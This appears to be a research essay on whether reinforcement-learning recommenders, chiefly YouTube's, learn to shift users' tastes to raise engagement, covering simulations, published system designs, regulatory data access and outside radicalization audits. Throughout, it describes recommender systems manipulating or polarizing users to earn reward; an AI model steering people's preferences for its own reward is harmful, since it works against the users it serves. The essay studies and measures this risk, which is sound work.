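A randomized test exposes people to the system that researchers suspect of manipulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts*, Carroll and colleagues proposed using records of how people responded to earlier recommenders to forecast a new system's effect on preferences before launch.

They represent a user's tastes and each item as directions. In their simulation, these are angles on a circle, and an item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's. An item that matches the user's tastes exactly is worth 1, one at right angles to them is worth 0, and one opposite to them is worth −1.

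A platform can't observe tastes, only the slate (the set of items it offered) and the user's choice. The method therefore assumes a formula that connects them:

chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the slate × e^(β × its value to the user)

The higher β is, the more consistently the user picks what suits her instead of choosing at random. The researchers train a neural network on past slates and choices. From each stretch of history, it estimates a probability distribution over the user's current tastes. The formula converts this distribution into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. The network learns how tastes change even though its training data contain only slates and choices.

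A simulation forecasts the effect of a new recommender. At each step, the recommender offers a slate to a simulated user. The simulation then draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds the slate and the choice to the user's history, and estimates the user's tastes again. Averaging many runs predicts how the recommender would change people's tastes.

To decide which shifts in taste should cause concern, Carroll and colleagues compare them with "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two baselines, the drift under a random recommender and no change from the user's initial tastes. The distance between actual and safe tastes is the value of the chosen items under the actual tastes minus the value of the same items under the safe ones.

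Suppose a user's tastes started at 130°, would have drifted to 80° with a random feed, and have ended up at 270°. An item at 270° is worth 1 to her now, but −0.77 by her initial tastes and −0.98 by the tastes she would have had with a random feed. The penalized recommender's reward is the sum of all three values, here −0.75, so moving her to 270° gains it little.

The simulation compared myopic recommenders (γ = 0) with reinforcement learning (γ = 0.99), with and without the penalty. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

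| Recommender | Value by current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The reinforcement learning (RL) system got 31% more engagement than the myopic system, but with items that users would have valued at about zero under their initial tastes. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty kept the RL system much closer to the safe shifts but reduced its engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic system. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might consider it large.

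Those figures rely on full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes worked. A real platform would have only the learned model, whose estimates were less accurate. For the unpenalized RL system, the model estimated the value at 1.28 by initial tastes and 2.05 by random-feed tastes, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09, so it made the shift look much milder than it was. The model still ranked this system below the penalized one, and a recommender trained entirely on simulated users from the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the "real" ones (a sum of 15.52 against 16.05). This check covered only RL systems, so it doesn't establish that the method can be used to distinguish a long horizon from a short one using logs.

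Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which an RL system would shift users to increase engagement. Users' choices were most consistent near 270°, and consistent users produced more engagement, so moving users there increased it. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can detect such a shift, but it can't show how often real recommenders cause one.

Several of the method's assumptions might not hold in real logs. The choice formula could be wrong, and although a modest error in it had little effect on the results in the simulation, larger errors made them worse. For instance, if an app starts playing videos automatically, views rise with no change in taste, but the model's estimates could wrongly show one. Different tastes can also lead to the same choices, and then no amount of data will separate them.

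The simulated logs were also unusually well suited to forecasting what people would have become with a random feed. Half came from a recommender that picked slates at random. In the other half, four out of five slates were the same even mix of content that the random-feed baseline uses. Real logs come mostly from systems tuned for engagement, so the same forecast would be largely extrapolation. The simulated histories were only ten steps long, and users had to choose something at every step and could not close the app.

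Finally, the "initial" tastes in a real log may belong to someone who has already used the platform for years. Carroll and colleagues suggest a second model that infers earlier tastes from later choices, but it loses some information. A platform could check the whole method fairly easily by forecasting the shift in tastes in each arm of a randomized test and then surveying the users.

### What outsiders can get

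Outside researchers have lost several sources of data. Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

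The main attempt to reverse this is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest rules cover services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These services must assess their own risks, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A regulator could presumably learn a platform's discount factor this way even if the public can't. The services must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but comparing its users with everyone else would be poor evidence because people who choose to switch feeds may already differ from those who don't.

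Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers can request public data directly from the platforms, but a national regulator must vet them before they can get non-public data. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, lists personalized recommendation histories and internal documentation among the things researchers could request, which is close to what the log-based method requires.

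The route to non-public data opened on October 28, 2025. In an earlier survey by Ireland's regulator, which handles 15 of the 25 designated services, 103 researchers expected to file 602 applications within a year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*. By May 19, 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes an official as saying that none had led to access at that point. Regulators still hadn't approved any by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

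One failed request shows how demanding the process is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. The deciding authority refused the request in February 2026, finding fault on five of seven criteria, including data security and the justification for the data requested. The applicants worked full time at two universities but couldn't prove that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the authority's official languages. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

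The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. It has fined X, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave it six months to carry the plan out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Outsiders can also read the platforms' risk assessments and audits, which Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, have put into a searchable library. These documents may help researchers establish what a recommender optimizes, but they cannot replace data on individual users.

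Records of A/B tests that platforms have already run would be the most useful for questions about the horizon. Bruns notes that researchers have asked for this kind of data. However, applicants have to guess what a platform holds, because platforms' published data catalogues are still superficial. Records of a test that varied γ would give outsiders grade 2 evidence. Grade 1 evidence would also require surveying the people in each arm, and Article 40 gives researchers access to data without obliging a platform to run a new experiment.

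## How far ahead YouTube's reinforcement learning looked

YouTube began optimizing its recommender for more than the next click in 2012, several years before it used reinforcement learning. Until then it had favored videos that drew clicks, and creators had learned to get clicks with exaggerated titles and racy thumbnails. That March, YouTube switched its main measure of success from views to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's engineering director, told Businessworld that the whole company had worked to increase views until then and was now deliberately reducing them.

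The change replaced the reward and also lengthened the horizon. In a post for creators, YouTube said it now suggested videos that would increase viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter", and that it was optimizing for longer sessions. The recommender could therefore credit a video with what someone watched after it. YouTube reported that people clicked less and watched more, which fits the prediction that clickbait loses out as the horizon grows. But rewarding watch time would have hurt clickbait even under a myopic recommender, since someone who closes a misleading video after ten seconds adds only ten seconds of watch time.

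Watch time then grew 50% a year for three years, according to a 2017 report cited in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Jamie Byrne, YouTube's director of content strategy, told Digiday that mobile sessions had reached an average of 40 minutes, and he credited the focus on watch time. But the new ranking may not explain all of this growth, because a month after the change YouTube began letting every creator run ads and keep part of the revenue, which gave people a reason to make more videos.

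### How the REINFORCE recommender learns

By early 2019 YouTube was using reinforcement learning in the strict sense. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommender built on REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The system is one of many candidate generators at YouTube, and a separate model ranks their suggestions, so it influences what people could see but doesn't make the final selection.

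The recommender represents each user's current interests as a list of numbers called the user state. After the user watches a video, a neural network combines the old state with that video and its context, such as the device and the time of day, to produce a new state. Videos the user doesn't click leave the state unchanged, because the researchers assumed that people hardly notice them.

Each video has its own list of numbers, and it gets a higher score the better it matches the user state. A formula called a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

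chance of picking a video = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all videos

A video that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The system's policy is the full set of probabilities of picking each video in every possible user state.

For each recommendation in the logs, training adds up the rewards that followed, discounting later ones. Chen and colleagues call this total the long-term reward and calculate it over 4 to 10 hours. For a video someone starts at 6 p.m., the total can include what they watch until some time between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. The algorithm then raises the probability of recommending each video in proportion to its total. If the reward were minutes watched, a video followed by two hours of viewing would get ten times the increase of one followed by twelve minutes.

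Most of the logs come from older recommenders with different habits, and without a correction the new system would partly copy them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. Suppose the old system picked the worst item ten times in 55 and the best only once in 55. An uncorrected learner ends up choosing the best item just 4.5% of the time and prefers the mediocre ones in the middle. The remedy, called off-policy correction, multiplies each logged example by

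new policy's chance of picking the video ÷ old systems' chance of picking it

If the old systems picked a video 1% of the time and the new one would pick it 5% of the time, that video therefore counts five times. With this correction, the learner in the example settles on the best item.

YouTube couldn't record the old systems' true probabilities, so a second softmax estimated them from the logs. The researchers also capped the multiplier at about 20 so that a rarely shown video wouldn't dominate the training just because one person watched for hours afterwards. When they raised the cap to about 150, watch time fell by 0.52%.

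The last step deals with the fact that YouTube shows a whole page of videos. A system trained to find the single best one puts nearly all its probability there and stops distinguishing the second best from the rest. If the system draws K videos and each draw has a chance π of producing a given video, that video appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training on this probability instead of π adds another multiplier:

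K × (1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a 1% chance per draw, 3.3 at 10% and 0.08 at 30%. Training sharply raises the probability of a good but unlikely video, then nearly stops raising it once the video is almost sure to make the page, which leaves room for others.

### Whether this system could learn to tamper

A horizon of 4 to 10 hours is long enough for some kinds of user tampering. Someone who watches ten-minute videos without a break sees 24 in four hours and 60 in ten. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarized its simulated users in only 30 recommendations. If real people's tastes can shift that much in an evening, YouTube's system had time to gain reward from the shift.

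Three weeks, however, is 50 times as long as ten hours. If it takes someone that long to move from football to betting tips, the early recommendations get no credit for the result. The system could still learn to keep people watching for an evening, for example by starting them on a series or showing them something that leaves them agitated. Doing this every night might well change them over a month, but the change would be a side effect that training didn't reward.

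Chen and colleagues calculate the update in a way that makes multi-step strategies harder to learn, even within the horizon. A complete correction would multiply three kinds of ratio comparing the new policy with the old one: how often they bring users into a given state, how likely they are to pick the logged video there, and how likely they are to make each recommendation that followed. Because this product varies wildly, the researchers kept only the ratio for the logged video. The update therefore ignores how the new policy would change which user states arise.

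The approximation affects how much credit tampering gets. Suppose the old systems showed a provoking post one time in ten to the invented user who clicks more after five in a row. In the logs, only one provoking post in 10,000 is followed by four more, so the first post gets almost no credit for the extra clicks that all five produce together. A complete correction would give that rare sequence more weight as the new policy came to favor provoking posts, but the approximation leaves it with the weight it had in the old logs. The error can be largest when the new policy differs most from the old ones, as when a system tries out a new strategy.

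Retraining can make up for some of this. If the system starts to show slightly more provoking posts, later logs will contain more runs of them. And if a single post changes the user a little, the system can learn directly from the logged effect over the next few hours.

Another design choice may be a bigger obstacle. Training updates the policy only on videos that earned some reward, and a video that the user didn't click earns none, whatever happened afterwards. The strategy in the political simulation relied on showing people articles that they rarely clicked. YouTube's system could learn to provoke people only from the provocative videos that they clicked.

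### What the live tests compared

Chen and colleagues tried each improvement on live users in A/B tests lasting several days. In every test, the control and test models used the same reward function. Because none of the tests varied the horizon, they can't show whether summing rewards over 4 to 10 hours changed users' behavior or their preferences.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
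| Training on data from exploration | +0.07% | not reported |
| Off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Exploration here means sampling videos from the softmax distribution instead of always showing the most probable ones. Doing this without changing the training made no significant difference to watch time. The 0.07% gain came when the researchers gave 5% of users the randomized version and trained a model partly on what those users did.

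The off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. But if total watch time didn't change, people spent about half a percent less time on each video, which could also mean that they gave up on more of them. With the top-K correction, people instead watched for more minutes but viewed slightly fewer videos. Setting K to 1, which removes that correction, reduced watch time by 0.66%.

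These gains came from learning better from logs and from choosing a page of recommendations more sensibly. A myopic recommender trained on the same logs would have had the same problems and might have benefited just as much from fixing them.

### SlateQ and the three-week test

A different Google team did compare a short horizon with a long one on YouTube. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) started with the model that ranked videos on the home page. It scored each video partly by the immediate engagement it was likely to produce. They replaced that estimate with one of long-term engagement and left the network's structure, inputs and predictions of other user responses unchanged.

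Their method, SlateQ, deals with the number of possible slates. Even 20 items make 1,140 different slates of three, and YouTube has far too many videos for a system to learn the value of each slate separately. SlateQ assumes that the user picks at most one item, and that what happens later depends only on that item. The value of a slate is then the sum, over its items, of

chance that the user picks the item × long-term value of the item

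The system learns the long-term values from pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. It sets a video's value to the immediate engagement it brought plus the discounted value of the slate at the next visit. If a video brings 6 minutes now, the next slate is worth 10 minutes and the discount is 0.9, the video is worth 15 minutes. Since the next slate's value includes an estimate of the visit after that, repeated training credits a video for engagement across a chain of later visits.

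Visits can be minutes or days apart, so Ie and colleagues discounted rewards by elapsed time. A reward t days later is multiplied by γ^(t/c), where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, a minute of viewing a week from now would count for about 48% of a minute today. The team capped each user's history at N days but published no values for N, γ or c, so the horizon could have been two days or several weeks.

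The test ran for three weeks on a small share of users. Users with the long-term ranker engaged more per session than those with the myopic one, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. This is grade 2 evidence. It shows that looking further ahead can change how much people watch, but it doesn't show whether their tastes changed, and the paper describes no follow-up in which both groups saw the same videos.

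Ie and colleagues describe a gain throughout the test, so the average shows no sign of the early loss that theory predicts from tampering. The average could still hide a loss among the few users whose tastes are easy to change. If changing those tastes takes three weeks, the system would also have had difficulty discovering and using the effect before the test ended.

The deployed version used a cautious form of reinforcement learning called SARSA. It estimates a video's value assuming that the system will keep recommending as it does now, then uses those estimates to pick the best slate. The system would need several rounds of training to learn a plan that pays off only if later recommendations also change.

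### A simulation with movable interests

Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ in a simulation where recommendations change what users like. Each simulated user has an interest between −1 and 1 in each of 20 topics and chooses among three suggested documents according to those interests. On average, documents on 14 of the topics are low quality and documents on the other six are high quality, but users learn a document's quality only after choosing it. Consuming a document tends to strengthen the user's existing like or dislike of its topic.

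Every user starts a session with 200 units of time. Each document uses four units, but a good one restores some of them, about three if its quality is 3. Good documents therefore lengthen the session, which gives a recommender with a long horizon a reason to get users interested in the high-quality topics, even if they would rather click on something else at first.

| Recommender | Engagement per session | Average quality |
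|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SARSA, as in the live test | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| Best long-term version | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best long-term version produced 5% more engagement than the myopic one and led users to better documents, although the average document was still below the midpoint of the quality scale. The version YouTube tried on real users increased engagement by only 1.3%.

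The researchers wrote that they wanted to see how their methods "learn to influence user interests". Kasirzadeh and Evans would call this an incentive to tamper, though many people would be glad of the result. The result is good because the researchers assumed that quality lengthens sessions. If they had assumed this of outrage instead, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for making users interested in outrage. The political simulation used nearly that assumption and produced polarization.

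The results also don't show how much users' interests changed. Ie and colleagues measured engagement and quality, and a recommender can raise both by choosing better documents on topics a user already likes.

### Chen's talk and "a different state"

Minmin Chen, lead author of the REINFORCE paper, gave a 33-minute talk, *Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, at an AI conference in February 2019. A few sentences from it attracted more attention than either paper. According to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), Kevin Roose of the New York Times found a recording with fewer than a thousand views and asked experts to translate the technical language.

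In the article that followed in June, Roose called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". He reported that Chen had described it as YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with views across the site up nearly 1%. He also quoted her saying it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The New Statesman wrote that the remark had "a dystopic ring".

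In reinforcement learning, however, "state" has a technical meaning. In Chen's system it is the list of numbers that summarizes a user's interests, and it changes every time the user watches something. Leading a user to a different state could mean changing what she cares about, or just that the system updated its summary after she watched a video about pottery. The first reading is plausible, because the researchers intended the numbers to represent evolving interests, but the remark alone is weak evidence that the system learned to change what people care about.

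Roose wrote that the algorithm was designed to predict which recommendations would expand users' tastes and get them to watch many more videos. The published method does credit a recommendation with later viewing, but the reward function that Chen and colleagues describe includes nothing about expanding tastes. A system could learn to broaden people's tastes without being designed to, if that increased viewing over the next few hours.

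A YouTube spokesman confirmed to Roose that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was its most successful in two years. He said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by counteracting a bias toward popular videos. His account fairly describes the off-policy correction but omits that the system summed rewards over several hours, which is the part that matters to the theory of manipulation.

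The article is mainly about Caleb Cain, a college dropout. In late 2014, YouTube recommended him a self-help video by a far-right commentator. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than twice as many as the year before, and Roose describes his transformation as complete by the election that November. If Chen's launch was the best in the two years before February 2019, it can't have happened much before early 2017. The reinforcement learning system therefore came too late to have radicalized Cain. The left-wing videos that eventually changed his mind began to appear in his recommendations in 2018, when the system may already have been running.

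Cain's history could still be evidence about the earlier watch-time recommender, which already optimized for longer sessions. But it is a single case with no comparison, and he was broke, depressed and looking for direction when he started.

YouTube officials told the newspaper that, in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video got recommendations that were more moderate on average. The company wouldn't share the data. Even if correct, the finding doesn't show whether people who start with moderate videos end up watching more extreme ones than they would have with another recommender. Most videos on YouTube are not extreme, so almost any recommender would show something milder after an extreme video. Hmm Daily (2019) accused the officials of knowing that they had built an addictive machine and being unable to admit it.

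### From watch time to satisfaction

Fortune (2019) reported in April that YouTube was developing a new metric called "quality watch time", partly to answer criticism that its service was addictive, but hadn't decided how it would work. YouTube used metrics of this kind as targets for most of its decisions, including how it paid staff, so a new one could affect the outer loop as well as the training.

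In a later post for YouTube, Goodrow described a measure called valued watchtime. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five. A model predicts everyone else's ratings. Goodrow cited his late nights watching random videos as an example of time that should count for less.

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* how a REINFORCE recommender can use such ratings. Only about 2% of people who receive a survey answer it, so roughly one in thousands of recorded interactions has a rating. The team added a second part to the network to predict the missing ratings, and combined its predictions with engagement to form the reward. They had compared ratings with behavior in more than two million interactions and found that people who watched the same fraction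 of an item could differ widely in satisfaction.

In live tests on a large platform not named in the paper, the new reward led the system to suggest more items that users found satisfying and fewer that they didn't. Likes went up and dislikes went down, although the reward didn't directly include either. The tests changed the reward but not the horizon, so they belong with the grade 3 evidence.

Google researchers found that people are more likely to answer surveys when they are satisfied, according to an abstract on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page. They corrected for this bias by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom respond.

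Even a perfect survey would not solve the problem of preference shift, as in the example of Bob the conspiracy theorist, because viewers rate each video by their tastes at the time. Goodrow acknowledged a version of this when he wrote that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. In response, YouTube has human evaluators assess such videos and trains classifiers to demote similar ones. That may limit shifts toward a few kinds of harmful content, but it does not remove the incentive to change users' preferences.

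Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with having no limits. This supports a more optimistic view of long horizons. If the videos were putting people off over time, a recommender trained to maximize watch time over months would have been rewarded for demoting them, even without a rule to do so.

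### Rewards that stand in for the next five months

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), another paper listed by Google Research, has the longest horizon in this line of work. The platform is again unnamed, but its billions of users make YouTube the obvious candidate. The researchers compared users who started with the same visiting frequency and identified behaviors that predicted more visits over the following five months. They then added those behaviors to the reward of a reinforcement learning recommender and reported better long-term results in live tests.

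One recommendation among thousands has very little effect on whether somebody is still visiting in five months, so training directly on that outcome would mostly fit noise. Such surrogates give the system a signal it can learn from within days. In effect, they credit recommendations for longer-term effects, but only through the behaviors that the researchers selected.

This restriction should make some forms of tampering harder. The system is rewarded only for the chosen behaviors and never sees the five-month outcome, so it can't learn an unexpected way of bringing people back. But if one of those behaviors tends to accompany a habit that people regret, the system will learn to encourage that habit. A behavior can also predict return visits without causing them. For example, enthusiasts may do something that casual users don't, but getting casual users to do it won't necessarily make them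 enthusiasts.

The group's papers continued to treat changes in users as a goal. The abstract of *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) calls serendipity (roughly, pleasant surprise at finding something unexpected) desirable because it "changes user states" and improves long-term experience. This is close to what Chen had said two years earlier. It suggests she meant introducing people to things they hadn't known they would like, although the phrase could also describe less welcome changes.

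### The Learned Ranking Function

By 2024 YouTube had moved long-term optimization into the stage that orders videos. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that launched on the watch page and then on the home page and Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. It uses a small neural network trained to maximize discounted future satisfaction, replacing a hand-designed formula whose settings an automated search had tuned.

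The system gives a video credit only for what it adds. When someone leaves a page without clicking, they often come back to YouTube later through another page, so leaving has some value too. Wu and colleagues subtract it:

lift = future satisfaction if the user clicks the video − future satisfaction if the user leaves the page

They then assume that the user goes down the list and at each video either clicks, leaves or moves on. Under that assumption they prove that the best order sorts videos by

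chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

Suppose a viewer would get 20 units of satisfaction later even if she left now. The numbers for these two videos are invented.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of leaving | Future satisfaction after a click | Score with lift | Score without subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 10% | 10% | 32 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
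| Football clip | 20% | 5% | 26 | 4.8 | 20.8 |

The lesson ranks above the clip only when the system subtracts the value of leaving, so that it counts just what each video adds. YouTube tested the system without this subtraction by setting the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across the platform fell by 0.46%. The watch page was apparently gaining at the expense of YouTube's other pages.

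In tests lasting on the order of a week, the first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over the old formula, and modeling how people leave a page added another 0.66%. Neither test isolates the effect of the horizon, because the first replaced the whole ranking formula and the second used the long-term reward in both arms.

Wu and colleagues don't publish the discount factor, but the system trains on records from the past few days. Nothing a viewer does two weeks after a recommendation can affect that recommendation's value, so the system again can't optimize for a shift that takes three weeks. This could change, because Wu and colleagues list temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that SlateQ uses, as a future direction. Those methods include an estimate of later visits in each visit's value, so a recommendation can get credit for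 behavior later than any single record covers.

In one respect, the Learned Ranking Function could learn tampering more easily than the 2019 system. Each version trains on the results of its own recommendations, collected from about 1% of YouTube's traffic. The training data therefore includes the user states that those recommendations lead to, so the system does not need the approximation that made multi-step strategies hard for REINFORCE to learn. However, the network has only about 10,000 parameters, which limits how elaborate a strategy it could represent.

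YouTube already trains many versions side by side, each on its own traffic, so a randomized test of the horizon would be fairly easy to set up.

YouTube's public statements in 2025 were much less specific. Todd Beaupré of YouTube said the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Search Engine Journal reported that clicks and watch time remained important alongside surveys. On an earnings call that October, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, credited the recommendation systems with "robust watch time growth" in Shorts and on televisions, according to PPC Land.

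## What outside studies found on YouTube

YouTube's published tests don't show whether viewers' tastes changed. Outside researchers have looked mostly for one such change, a drift toward extreme politics. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube seemed to recommend ever more extreme versions of whatever someone watched, and might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics call this progression a rabbit hole. In a filter bubble, recommendations stay similar to what a person already watches but don't necessarily get more extreme.

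The theory doesn't predict either one, since the tastes that earn a recommender the most reward might be for conspiracy theories or for three-hour chess podcasts. A myopic recommender could also lead people into a rabbit hole if each video made a slightly more extreme one the most likely next click. Evidence for or against rabbit holes therefore reveals little by itself about a recommender's horizon.

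### Commenters who moved to the far right

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political communities. The Alt-right promotes white supremacist ideas, the "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views, and the Alt-lite falls between the two. The researchers couldn't see what people watched, so they tracked commenters from year to year, using 72 million comments.

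The researchers could still track some of the people who had commented only on the two milder communities' videos in 2017. About 12% of them commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. Around 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had started out in the milder communities.

This is good evidence that some people moved toward the far right, but it can't show how many moved away. Everyone in the tracked groups started with no comments on Alt-right videos, so the number who had commented on one could only rise. Alt-right channels also published most of their videos from 2016 onward, which gave people who already agreed with them more to comment on.

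Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed five of them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer reached an Alt-right channel about one time in 25 through channel recommendations and about one time in 2,000 through video recommendations. The researchers wrote that they couldn't draw strong conclusions about the recommender's part in the migration, because they had only a snapshot of its recommendations and none that were personalized.

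Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reached the opposite conclusion about radicalization in *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), after classifying 816 channels and simulating logged-out viewers. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues criticize both audits for using accounts with no watch history, which can't show how the system treats real users. This is a bigger problem for studying long-horizon optimization, because user tampering depends on what a system has learned about a person, and it can learn almost nothing about a logged-out visitor.

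### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used browsing panel data to analyze 21 million video views by 309,813 Americans on desktop computers from January 2016 to December 2019. The share of watch time that went to far-right channels rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, although the group that mainly watched them shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016. The share for "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps with the Intellectual Dark Web, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

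The most useful result is from Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who found that far-right videos were spread almost evenly through sessions of at least 20 videos, with slightly more near the start. If YouTube had learned the strategy from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, provoking people early in a session and exploiting their stronger views later, these videos should have been more common toward the end. Longer sessions also contained a smaller proportion of far-right videos than short ones.

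YouTube's REINFORCE recommender summed rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a long session is about the right length for detecting its effects. But the analysis pools four years of sessions, and the system was running for only some of that time. The analysis would also miss a change that built up over several weeks, or one that affected few viewers.

Recommendations weren't the main route to far-right videos. About 36% of views came straight after another YouTube video, 8% after the homepage, and 41% after a page outside YouTube. The far-right group was also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people bring their tastes to YouTube. But someone who acquired a taste on YouTube would probably read those sites too, so we can't tell from the overlap which came first.

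That panel didn't record which videos YouTube recommended. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that saved the recommendations on each video page from July to December 2020. They compared "extremist" channels, such as David Duke's, with "alternative" channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. They defined a rabbit hole as an event that meets four conditions, and each row of the table adds one.

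| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About one visit in 10,000 qualified. The share of people is less reassuring, since 3% of YouTube's users would be many millions, though the table doesn't show that any of them changed their views. The last condition also limits the count to the start of a rabbit hole, because if a recommendation persuades somebody to subscribe, none of the similar videos they watch afterwards can qualify.

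A few people did most of the viewing, with 0.6% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers with hostile attitudes toward women watched far more of both alternative and extremist channels. The statistical model predicted 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. Most participants had answered the questions about sexism in 2018, two years before the researchers recorded their viewing, which suggests that the attitudes came first. But some of these people may already have been watching such videos before 2018, and Chen, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible viewers may have been radicalized before the study began.

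### Accounts trained to have a political taste

Automated accounts let researchers observe personalized recommendations without recruiting participants. Haroon and colleagues created 100,000 of them. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps.

YouTube mostly recommended videos like the ones the accounts had been watching. The first suggestion on the homepage was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for accounts trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing 58% of the time for those trained on very left-wing videos. This is some support for filter bubbles, although both kinds of account saw opposing videos too. Recommendations grew only slightly more extreme along the trail. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing accounts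 and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing ones.

Haroon and colleagues were more concerned about channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one. Even a steady 2% chance at each of 20 steps would produce a figure of about 33%. The list is also broad, since it covers the Intellectual Dark Web, which includes Joe Rogan's podcast.

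Audits of this kind can reach opposite conclusions about the direction of the bias. Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube favored the right, whereas Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, using six invented viewers, found that it favored the left (*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, 2023).

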